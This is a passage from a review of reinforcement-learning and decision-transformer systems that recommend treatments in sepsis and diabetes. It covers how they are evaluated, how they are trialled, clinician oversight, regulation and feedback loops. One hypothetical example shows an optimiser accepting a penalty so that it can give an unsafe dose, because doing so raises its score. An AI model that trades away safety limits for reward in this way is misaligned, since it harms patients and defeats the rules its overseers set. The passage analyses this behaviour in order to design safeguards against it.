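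Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited in a similar way. When a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it gets almost no weight in the system's score if the system would have chosen different doses.

They also built their own version with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. It again scored well above the doctors. But it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

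In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that a single patient proves little. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. They also objected, fairly, that the critics' replication used a different model and left out everyone who received only one of the drugs or neither, although deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest choices in intensive care.

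The reply accepted that importance sampling counts only the healthiest patients when it evaluates the no-drug policy, but denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score. It argued that a system that benefited from this bias would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the criticism, but a system could recommend more vasopressor on average and still have a score that leaves out deaths where it disagreed with the doctors. The reply also says that little can be inferred when the AI Clinician's policy differs from the doctors', but any improvement would depend on those decisions.

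Komorowski and colleagues added two checks. They simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The close match shows only that their patient model reproduces usual care. They also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves nearly a third of states where doctors had chosen them 5% of the time or less.

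The two teams also disagreed about goals. Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include short-term results such as blood pressure, so that the system would learn what vasopressors do. Komorowski and colleagues replied that, in trials, treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes worsened survival. The same question applies to the Medical Decision Transformer's two kinds of target.

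The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Later versions and re-analyses

Later retrospective work changed the system but did not settle whether its advice would help patients. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presents a successor, AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both the doctors and the original system on three estimators. For importance sampling, the researchers capped each patient's weight at ten billion, a limit so high that one patient could still outweigh all the others.

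*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) raises a problem with comparing learned policies to doctors by estimated value. The estimates for doctors often assume that they choose at random within each state, in the proportions seen in the records. Real doctors use information that the state omits, so they may achieve better outcomes than a learned policy even when their estimated value is lower. The paper also found that adding a reward for short-term improvement brought the learned policy closer to what doctors did.

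In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and counted how often the AI Clinician's recommendations met each definition. It made fewer hazardous choices than doctors for three of the hazards, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. They then retrained it with a reward that penalised such choices. This kind of audit is more trustworthy than a value estimate because it doesn't need to estimate what would have happened to the patient, but it covers only the hazards that someone thought to list.

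### From the database to the bedside

The first prospective study, XP1, was to run the AI Clinician in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, with the results hidden from the doctors on duty. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a second stage would show clinicians the recommendations to find out whether they accepted them and whether the technology worked. The ethics committee gave its opinion in January 2022.

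*AI Clinician XP2*, the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration for the next study, reports that the XP1 researchers presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors, developed a connection to live records, and checked the system's safety on current British patients. XP2 would run the system on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with 64 planned participants, counting both doctors and patients. Its aim was to test feasibility before a large randomised trial.

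XP2's registration lists it as "not yet enrolling". A second copy of the registration, titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists its status as "unknown", with a planned completion date of June 2023 and a last update in February 2023. Neither study appears to have any published results. XP2 may have taken place without its registration being updated, but eight years after the original claim there is no public evidence on whether the AI Clinician improves survival.

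### Other learned policies

At least one reinforcement-learning system has guided patients' treatment. RL-DITR, described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learned from the records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes how to adjust insulin doses. Its developers first compared its doses with doctors' doses and then used it to treat 16 patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none of them had severe low blood sugar.

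The trial had no comparison group. Glucose usually falls when hospital staff measure it several times a day and adjust insulin, so the result doesn't show that RL-DITR did better than a doctor would have. The absence of severe episodes is also weak evidence of safety, because with 16 patients the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The trial does show that a learned insulin policy can be used on a ward, which has not yet been done with a decision transformer.

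The 2025 study of vasopressin, a drug that doctors often add when another vasopressor isn't enough, was much larger but didn't affect anyone's treatment. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers trained a model on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on the records of nearly 11,000 others. The model often recommended starting the drug earlier than doctors did. Patients whose care matched its advice were less likely to die in hospital, and those who started even earlier than it advised did worse. The second finding counts against the simple explanation that earlier treatment always goes with better care. The result justifies a trial, which is still needed because hidden confounding is possible.

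In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested one system on patient records and with doctors. The system compares a patient with similar past patients, predicts the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest risk. On the records of 6,928 patients, the estimated value of its policy, calculated with weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower. That deficit could have been due to chance, but the system's performance relative to doctors was significantly worse, statistically, for these patients than for the others.

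Next, 228 American critical-care physicians made decisions about written descriptions of six complex cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Physicians working without the system chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time. Always following its top recommendation would have done so 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation reached 56.3%, which wasn't significantly better than working without it. (How they used the advice belongs to the next section.)

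The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and an expert panel can be wrong about which treatment is best. But a system that beat doctors on average in the records gave worse advice than doctors did in the cases where they would most want help, which a single average score would not have shown.

Another type of study tests only whether the advice looks reasonable. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to tell a system's recommendations for ventilated patients from human clinicians' decisions. If they can't, that would show only that the advice resembles normal practice.

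| Study | Did the advice affect real treatment? | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, 2018 | No | Doctors' recorded treatment | Estimated survival |
| XP1 | No, in the shadow stage | Doctors' decisions | Safety and technical feasibility |
| RL-DITR trial | Yes, for 16 patients | The same patients before treatment | Blood glucose |
| Vasopressin timing | No | Patients whose care didn't match the advice | Deaths in hospital |
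| Sivaraman and colleagues | No | Physicians without advice | Experts' ratings of decisions |

### Randomised trials in intensive care

Most randomised trials of computer advice have tested something other than learned treatment policies. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for trials published up to November 2025 and found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. In eight trials, the system improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse, but it reduced deaths in only two of the ten.

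The two successful studies tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system. Both systems alert staff to patients at risk, and the staff choose the treatment. A correct warning can help because doctors already know how to respond, whereas a treatment policy has to choose the right treatment itself. Their success is therefore weak evidence for systems that recommend doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, concludes that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective.

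More recent trials often test language models. Clinical Trials Arena describes one that randomised 66 physicians, who treated 301 patients, to receive AI feedback on how well they followed a standard sepsis protocol. The trial measured compliance with the protocol, which helps patients only if the protocol itself improves their health.

### Where decision transformers stand on the evidence ladder

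Zhao arranges the evidence for such systems in six levels, each depending on those below it. The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the clinical decision transformers.

| Rung | Question | Clinical decision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Partly. The diabetes goal omits low blood sugar, and the reward for Ortho PeriFT has no published definition |
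| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Doubtful. Doctors' unrecorded reasons could explain the results |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Attempted, with small gains or unreliable evaluators |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A few tests on severity groups, smaller datasets or second databases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real care? | No published study found |
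| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Not yet relevant |

Most published work has reached the third rung without securing the second. The Continuous-Time Decision Transformer has been tested only on simulated patients, so it has yet to reach the second rung.

Zhao treats retrospective results as early findings that can help discard poor policies before any patient is exposed to them. The ladder continues beyond testing on a second hospital's database because a new policy changes treatment, which changes the condition patients are in at the next decision. A model may therefore perform well at first and then face states its training data hardly covered.

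The ladder doesn't specify how many similar patients are enough or how large a hidden confounder a result should withstand, so two reviewers could place the same model on different rungs. Zhao calls for more evidence when a system's actions are immediate and hard to reverse. By that standard, a vasopressor dose needs stronger evidence than a suggestion to add a diabetes drug when the next visit is three months away.

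### Silent running

In a silent trial, the model runs on live records, but the clinicians treating the patient don't see its output. Brooks describes a silent trial of a sepsis prediction model in which researchers spent nine months studying where the model succeeded and failed before it went live.

For a goal-conditioned model, doctors should also enter the goal they would choose for each patient. Researchers would then learn which goals doctors want, how often the records contain enough similar patients to support those goals, and whether the recommendations change when the goal does. Setting goals this way also avoids goal leakage.

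Independent doctors can check the hidden recommendations for dangerous ones. If 1% are dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Silent running can't measure the benefit to patients, because it doesn't change their treatment.

### Randomising who sees the advice

Researchers can measure the benefit of a model's advice by having every doctor enter a goal, then showing the advice for only a random half of the patients. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the effect of offering the advice, including when doctors ignore it.

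Researchers can also randomise units other than individual patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Point of Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* describes a language-model trial in which individual intensive-care patients are assigned to AI-assisted or standard care. A doctor who learns from the advice for one patient may apply it to the next, which makes the groups more alike. Tundra Space's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians* describes a pilot in Seoul that instead switched doctors between AI and no AI by work period. Randomising whole hospitals limits this spillover further.

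Trials that randomise larger units, such as doctors, need more patients because people treated by the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, a trial that randomises doctors needs 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, times as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

When treatment decisions are made every few hours, researchers could randomise whether the advice appears each time. Zhao recommends this micro-randomised design for phone messages and similar interventions. It could test whether the short-term organ-score targets work within four hours, but not whether the advice saves lives, because nearly every patient would receive some advice.

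### Randomising the goal

None of these comparisons shows whether the choice of goal matters. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning an HbA1c target of 6.5% or 7.5% to patients for whom both are medically acceptable, then giving their doctors the model's advice for that target. The ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR trials similarly randomised blood-sugar targets. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials that randomised blood-pressure targets in sepsis and found no difference in mortality.

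This would show how many patients reach their assigned target and whether the lower target benefits them. It wouldn't show that the model helped, because doctors told to aim for 6.5% would treat more intensively even without it. A combined trial could randomise both the target and whether doctors see the advice, giving four groups. If the difference in HbA1c between the two targets is larger with the advice than without it, the model is helping doctors bring HbA1c closer to the chosen target. Detecting that increase takes about four times as many patients as detecting an equally large overall effect of the advice.

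### How many patients a trial needs

For an average such as HbA1c, the number of patients in each of two equal groups is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where d is the true difference and SD is the standard deviation between patients. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Lee and colleagues predicted a fall of 0.09 points with the "normal" goal. If HbA1c has a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial would need

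n = 2 × 7.84 × 1² / 0.09² = about 1,940

patients per group, or nearly 3,900 in all. The other rows use the same error limits:

| Difference to detect | Assumption | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c lower by 0.09 points | SD of 1 point | 1,940 |
| HbA1c lower by 0.3 points | SD of 1 point | 175 |
| SAPS-II lower by 0.19 points | SD of 15 points | 98,000 |
| Deaths reduced from 25% to 20% | | 1,090 |
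| Deaths reduced from 25% to 23% | | 7,150 |

The SAPS-II row uses the Medical Decision Transformer's predicted advantage over behaviour cloning, which is a fifth of a point. No hospital would run a trial of that size to detect such a small difference, so the model would need a much larger predicted benefit to justify one.

A trial needs even more patients when the model often agrees with the doctors, because the advice changes fewer prescriptions. For example, the advice might differ from the doctor's plan for a quarter of patients, and doctors might accept it in half of those cases. If each changed prescription lowers HbA1c by 0.3 points, the average difference across all patients is only 0.0375 points, and the trial needs about 11,000 patients per group.

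A more efficient design has the doctor enter a plan first and randomises only the patients whose plan differs from the model's recommendation. The average difference among these patients is 0.15 points, so about 700 per group are enough. Researchers would have to screen about 5,600 patients to find them, instead of enrolling 22,000. However, writing down a plan may itself change how doctors treat patients.

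A trial large enough to show a benefit can still be too small to detect a harm. If severe low blood sugar affects 1% of patients under usual care and the advice doubles that to 2%, detecting the increase takes about 2,300 patients per group. A trial with 175 per group could show that HbA1c fell by 0.3 points, but it would record only about two severe episodes under usual care and three or four with the advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

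## What stands between a bad recommendation and the patient?

A trial of a few hundred patients can miss a harm that affects one in a hundred, so a hospital using one of these models would also need ways to stop individual bad recommendations. Software rules can block some before anyone sees them, and doctors can reject others. Regulators decide what a developer must show before selling the system, and the hospital has to notice if the advice gets worse later.

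### Limits the model can't trade away

Fixed rules can block a treatment regardless of what the model predicts. For example, US labelling rules out metformin for patients with severely reduced kidney function, so a fixed rule can remove every drug combination containing metformin for these patients. Other rules cap doses or block drugs that interact dangerously. All these rules run after the model, alongside any check that withholds advice about rarely used treatments.

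A designer could instead subtract points from the reward whenever the system makes a dangerous choice. Zhao warns against relying on this for firm clinical exclusions, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. Suppose a sepsis system earns 1 point for each four-hour step with blood pressure in range and loses 5 points for a dose above the safe maximum. If it predicts that one excessive dose would bring eight more steps in range, giving that dose raises its predicted score by three points.

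Penalties are even less suitable for a decision transformer, because it conditions on the total return. A patient with 12 good steps and no excessive dose has a return of 12, and so does a patient with 17 good steps and one excessive dose. A requested return of 12 therefore doesn't specify which patient's treatment the network should imitate. Naming in the prompt the state to avoid would distinguish the two, but the network's recommendations could still lead to that state.

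Fixed rules also have gaps. The kidney rule needs a kidney test result, and the diabetes records often lacked laboratory results. A missing result should prompt a request for the test, not count as a pass. Limits on single doses can also miss a dangerous total, since 1,000 ml of fluid every four hours adds up to six litres a day. The diabetes model doesn't recommend doses, so dose limits would have to run in the prescribing software after the doctor chooses a dose.

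Blocking a treatment can also make the next one look more strongly recommended than it was. If the model gives 90% to a forbidden combination and 6% and 4% to two others, removing the first and rescaling the rest produces 60% and 40%. The system should show the doctor that it blocked the model's first choice, because the treatment now at 60% originally had only 6%.

Rules of this kind don't catch a treatment that is permitted but wrong for the patient. Both doses in Example 4 could be well within the limits, and the model would still recommend the worse one.

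### What a relevance map can show

A doctor who sees an odd recommendation may want to know what led to it. The obvious place to look is the transformer's attention weights, but Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that these are a noisy guide to which inputs mattered. For the Medical Decision Transformer they used a more elaborate method to build a relevance map:

1. Each token starts with relevance only to itself.
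2. At each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the score of the recommended dose would change if that weight rose slightly.
3. It sets negative results to zero and averages the rest across the layer's parallel sets of attention weights.
4. It uses these averages to update the map from the layers before.

Finally, the researchers adjust for the fact that each position can use earlier tokens but not later ones, which would otherwise make early tokens look too important.

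The third step drops negative products from the map. An attention weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0.2, but a larger weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.3 contributes nothing. The map therefore shows mostly what supported the recommended dose and leaves out what counted against it, although a doctor deciding whether to reject the dose would want to see both.

For one sample patient, the map for the fifth dose gave the most relevance to the second and third time steps and highlighted the liver score among the organ-score targets. Rahman and colleagues suggest that clinicians can take a model's reliance on clinically irrelevant features as a sign that its advice may be unsound. Their example looks like such a sign, because doctors don't give fluids or vasopressors to correct the liver score.

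A plausible map is harder to interpret. In Example 4, the map might highlight blood pressure, which a doctor would check, even though the model recommended the worse dose. The error is in what the model learned about the dose and survival, which the map doesn't test. Zhao likewise argues that the plausibility of an after-the-fact explanation is no evidence that it reflects real causes. Researchers can check whether a map describes the model correctly by changing the highlighted reading and seeing whether the recommendation changes, but passing this test wouldn't show that the dose suits the patient.

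### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. For each of six sepsis patients, the doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. They also asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

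Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected it. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors didn't stop about 13, and for about six of those they didn't ask for help either.

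The simulation probably made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and doctors responded the same way, out of 1,000 recommendations they would reject about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Most of the rejected advice would be safe, and patients would lose any benefit it offered.

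Colleagues can weaken this safeguard too. Each doctor had one unsafe case in which the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

Doctors may also check a system's recommendations less carefully once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Reading an image is a different task from choosing a dose, so the effect may not be the same size for treatment recommendations.

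There is similar evidence for drug choice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for written cases. Five experts had scored each drug as 0, 0.5 or 1 for each case. The clinicians' average scores were:

| Advice shown | Average score |
|---|---|
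| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect, without an explanation | 0.298 |
| Incorrect, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |
| Incorrect, with four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |

Incorrect advice significantly lowered clinicians' average score. Correct advice raised it slightly, but that gain could have been due to chance. Across all cases with advice, clinicians scored 0.356, no better than they did alone, although the top recommendations would have scored 0.667. Their confidence was about the same whether the advice was right or wrong. In one case, the incorrect advice was to prescribe venlafaxine to a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs. A simple drug-disease warning could have flagged it.

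### Whether explanations help

The last row of the table suggests that an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. The evidence is weak, because the scores didn't differ significantly between explanations. But none of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied 86 intensive-care doctors prescribing on a computer for sepsis patients. Seeing an AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doctors who saw none. The shift was no larger, at 85 ml an hour, when the suggestion came with an explanation listing the most important features. How useful doctors rated the explanations didn't predict whether they followed the advice.

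In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward had looked. Each recommendation came with four explanations, including its predicted effect on mortality and similar cases from the training data. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. The explanations received an average of 94 glances each when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, and the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. In the same data, Festor and colleagues found no sign that doctors went back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong.

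How doctors use the advice may matter more than how the system explains it. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw the advice did much better than the system's top recommendations. In at least 24% of decisions, they chose one of the best treatments although the system hadn't ranked it first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors assess the patient before seeing any advice and practise in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations.

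### Does setting the goal change a doctor's trust?

None of these experiments let doctors set a goal. Rahman and colleagues present goal setting as a way for clinicians to guide the model, but they don't report testing it with clinicians, so its effect on trust appears to be untested.

A doctor who has asked the model for a certain blood pressure may assume the recommended dose will achieve it, and check the dose less. But the doctor could also test the model by changing the goal and seeing whether the dose changes. Festor and colleagues note that intensive-care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. A goal prompt fits that practice well, but this is also a reason to worry, because the models described here wouldn't flag an unsuitable target the way an experienced nurse would.

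Researchers could randomise doctors either to set the goal or to receive one that another doctor had set for the same patient, and show both groups the same recommendations, some of them unsafe. If doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations when given a goal but 73% when they set it themselves, the study would need about 265 decisions on unsafe recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more decisions if each doctor made several of them.

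### When the software counts as a medical device in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. In guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as heart tracings, or patterns of repeated measurements.
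2. It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without giving a specific treatment directive.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

The guidance isn't binding and doesn't mention decision transformers, but its examples make the likely answers fairly clear:

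| Model | Likely status | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Decision Transformer (diabetes) | Probably a device | It recommends one combination where several may be suitable, and a doctor can't easily review the basis |
| Medical Decision Transformer and ClinSDT (sepsis) | Device | The decisions are urgent, and the input includes repeated vital signs |
| Ortho PeriFT (surgery) | Device | It analyses blood-pressure waveforms, and the decisions are urgent |

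The diabetes model is the only close case. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) reports that the 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific answer as a device, and that the new version drops that wording. A specific treatment directive still fails the third condition, but the FDA says it won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Diabetes patients often have several suitable options, so this exception may not apply. Showing a ranked list instead of a single treatment would solve this problem.

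The fourth condition is harder to meet. In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer drugs by their results in clinical studies isn't a device, because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in the same way but leaves out this information is a device. A transformer trained on hospital records has no equivalent reports to show. The law firm Snell & Wilmer also concludes that the new guidance makes things harder for "black box" models.

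Adding a safety feature can change a system's regulatory status. Continuous glucose monitors can reveal episodes of low blood sugar that clinic tests miss, but the FDA counts their readings as a pattern, so a diabetes model that analysed them would fail the first condition for exemption from regulation as a medical device.

If software counts as a device, the FDA can require clearance or approval before it is sold, but that status alone doesn't show that its advice helps patients. Policy is still changing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. Models that hospitals build for themselves are particularly awkward to regulate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework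 for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

### European rules and dates

Rule 11 of the European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software intended to guide treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that recommends doses for sepsis would probably be in class III. An independent body has to assess software in any of these classes before a company can sell it.

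The AI Act treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds duties beyond those in the device rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper, these include monitoring after sale. The Act also requires developers to design for human oversight, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment setting this date is in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, while stand-alone systems in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, have a deadline of 2 December 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the regulated products include medical devices, whose original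 date was 2 August 2027, and that a proposal to move devices into a separate part of the Act was rejected in the final text.

IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so a system that both ranked emergency patients and recommended their treatment might have to meet the earlier deadline. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

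### When medical practice changes

A model can become less reliable after launch even if nobody changes it. Suppose a new class of diabetes drug becomes available and the model's 12 drug groups don't include it. A patient who takes metformin and the new drug then appears in the data as taking metformin alone. Metformin alone might work for 20% of patients, and the two drugs together for 60%. If half of the patients recorded as taking metformin alone also take the new drug, the recorded success rate for metformin alone rises from 20% to 40%. A model retrained on these records would overrate metformin, and it still couldn't recommend the new drug.

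Zhao advises hospitals to monitor which treatments the system recommends, how patients in different groups fare, how uncertain the predictions are, how often doctors override them, and whether data quality has changed. A large change should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new evaluation. Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off.

A fall in the override rate from 30% to 10% could mean that the advice has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it. Having clinicians review a random sample of accepted recommendations would help distinguish the two.

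### When the model learns from its own advice

Developers can retrain a model on recent records as practice changes, but once doctors follow its advice, those records partly reflect its earlier recommendations.

**Example 6.** A hospital starts using the model from Example 4. The model recommends the low dose for everyone, although the high dose is five points better for both mild and severe cases. Doctors accept the advice for all mild cases. For severe cases they prescribe as before, so 80% still get the high dose. The record still doesn't show severity.

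| | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given the low dose | 50% | 60% |
| Recorded success on the low dose | 72% | 73% |
| Recorded success on the high dose | 53% | 45% |
| Retrained model's probability for the low dose, given "success" | 58% | 71% |
| Success among all patients | 62.5% | 62.0% |

The overall success rate has fallen because 100 of every 1,000 patients, all mild cases, switched from the better dose to the worse one. Yet the model now agrees with doctors more often, and patients who received the recommended dose did much better than those who didn't. The low dose also appears 28 points better than the high dose, up from 19, and retraining makes the model more confident. If doctors eventually gave everyone the low dose, success would fall to 60%, and the new records would include no high-dose patients whose results could reveal the mistake.

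A goal-conditioned model can create a similar loop without any hidden severity, because its recommendations depend partly on how often doctors already choose each treatment. Suppose 55% of patients receive drug A, which works 60% of the time, and 45% receive drug B, which works 66% of the time. Given the goal "success", the model assigns drug A a probability of 53%, so A is its top choice. If half of the doctors who would have chosen B now follow the model, A's share rises to 77.5%, and the retrained model assigns A a probability of 76%. Brun and Sun's proof that repeated conditioning finds the best treatment doesn't apply, because it requires patients to receive treatments in proportion to the model's probabilities.

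The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. A first step is to record the recommendation, the system version, the goal the doctor entered, the doctor's plan before seeing the recommendation, and the reason for any override. These records would let researchers separate independent prescriptions from those the model influenced, but they would not remove the hidden confounding.

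The hospital could also withhold the advice for a random group of patients and compare outcomes. But in Example 6 the difference is only half a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 147,000 patients in each group. If doctors considered both doses acceptable for mild cases, a trial could instead randomise the dose itself. With about 900 of these patients in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that the high dose works better.
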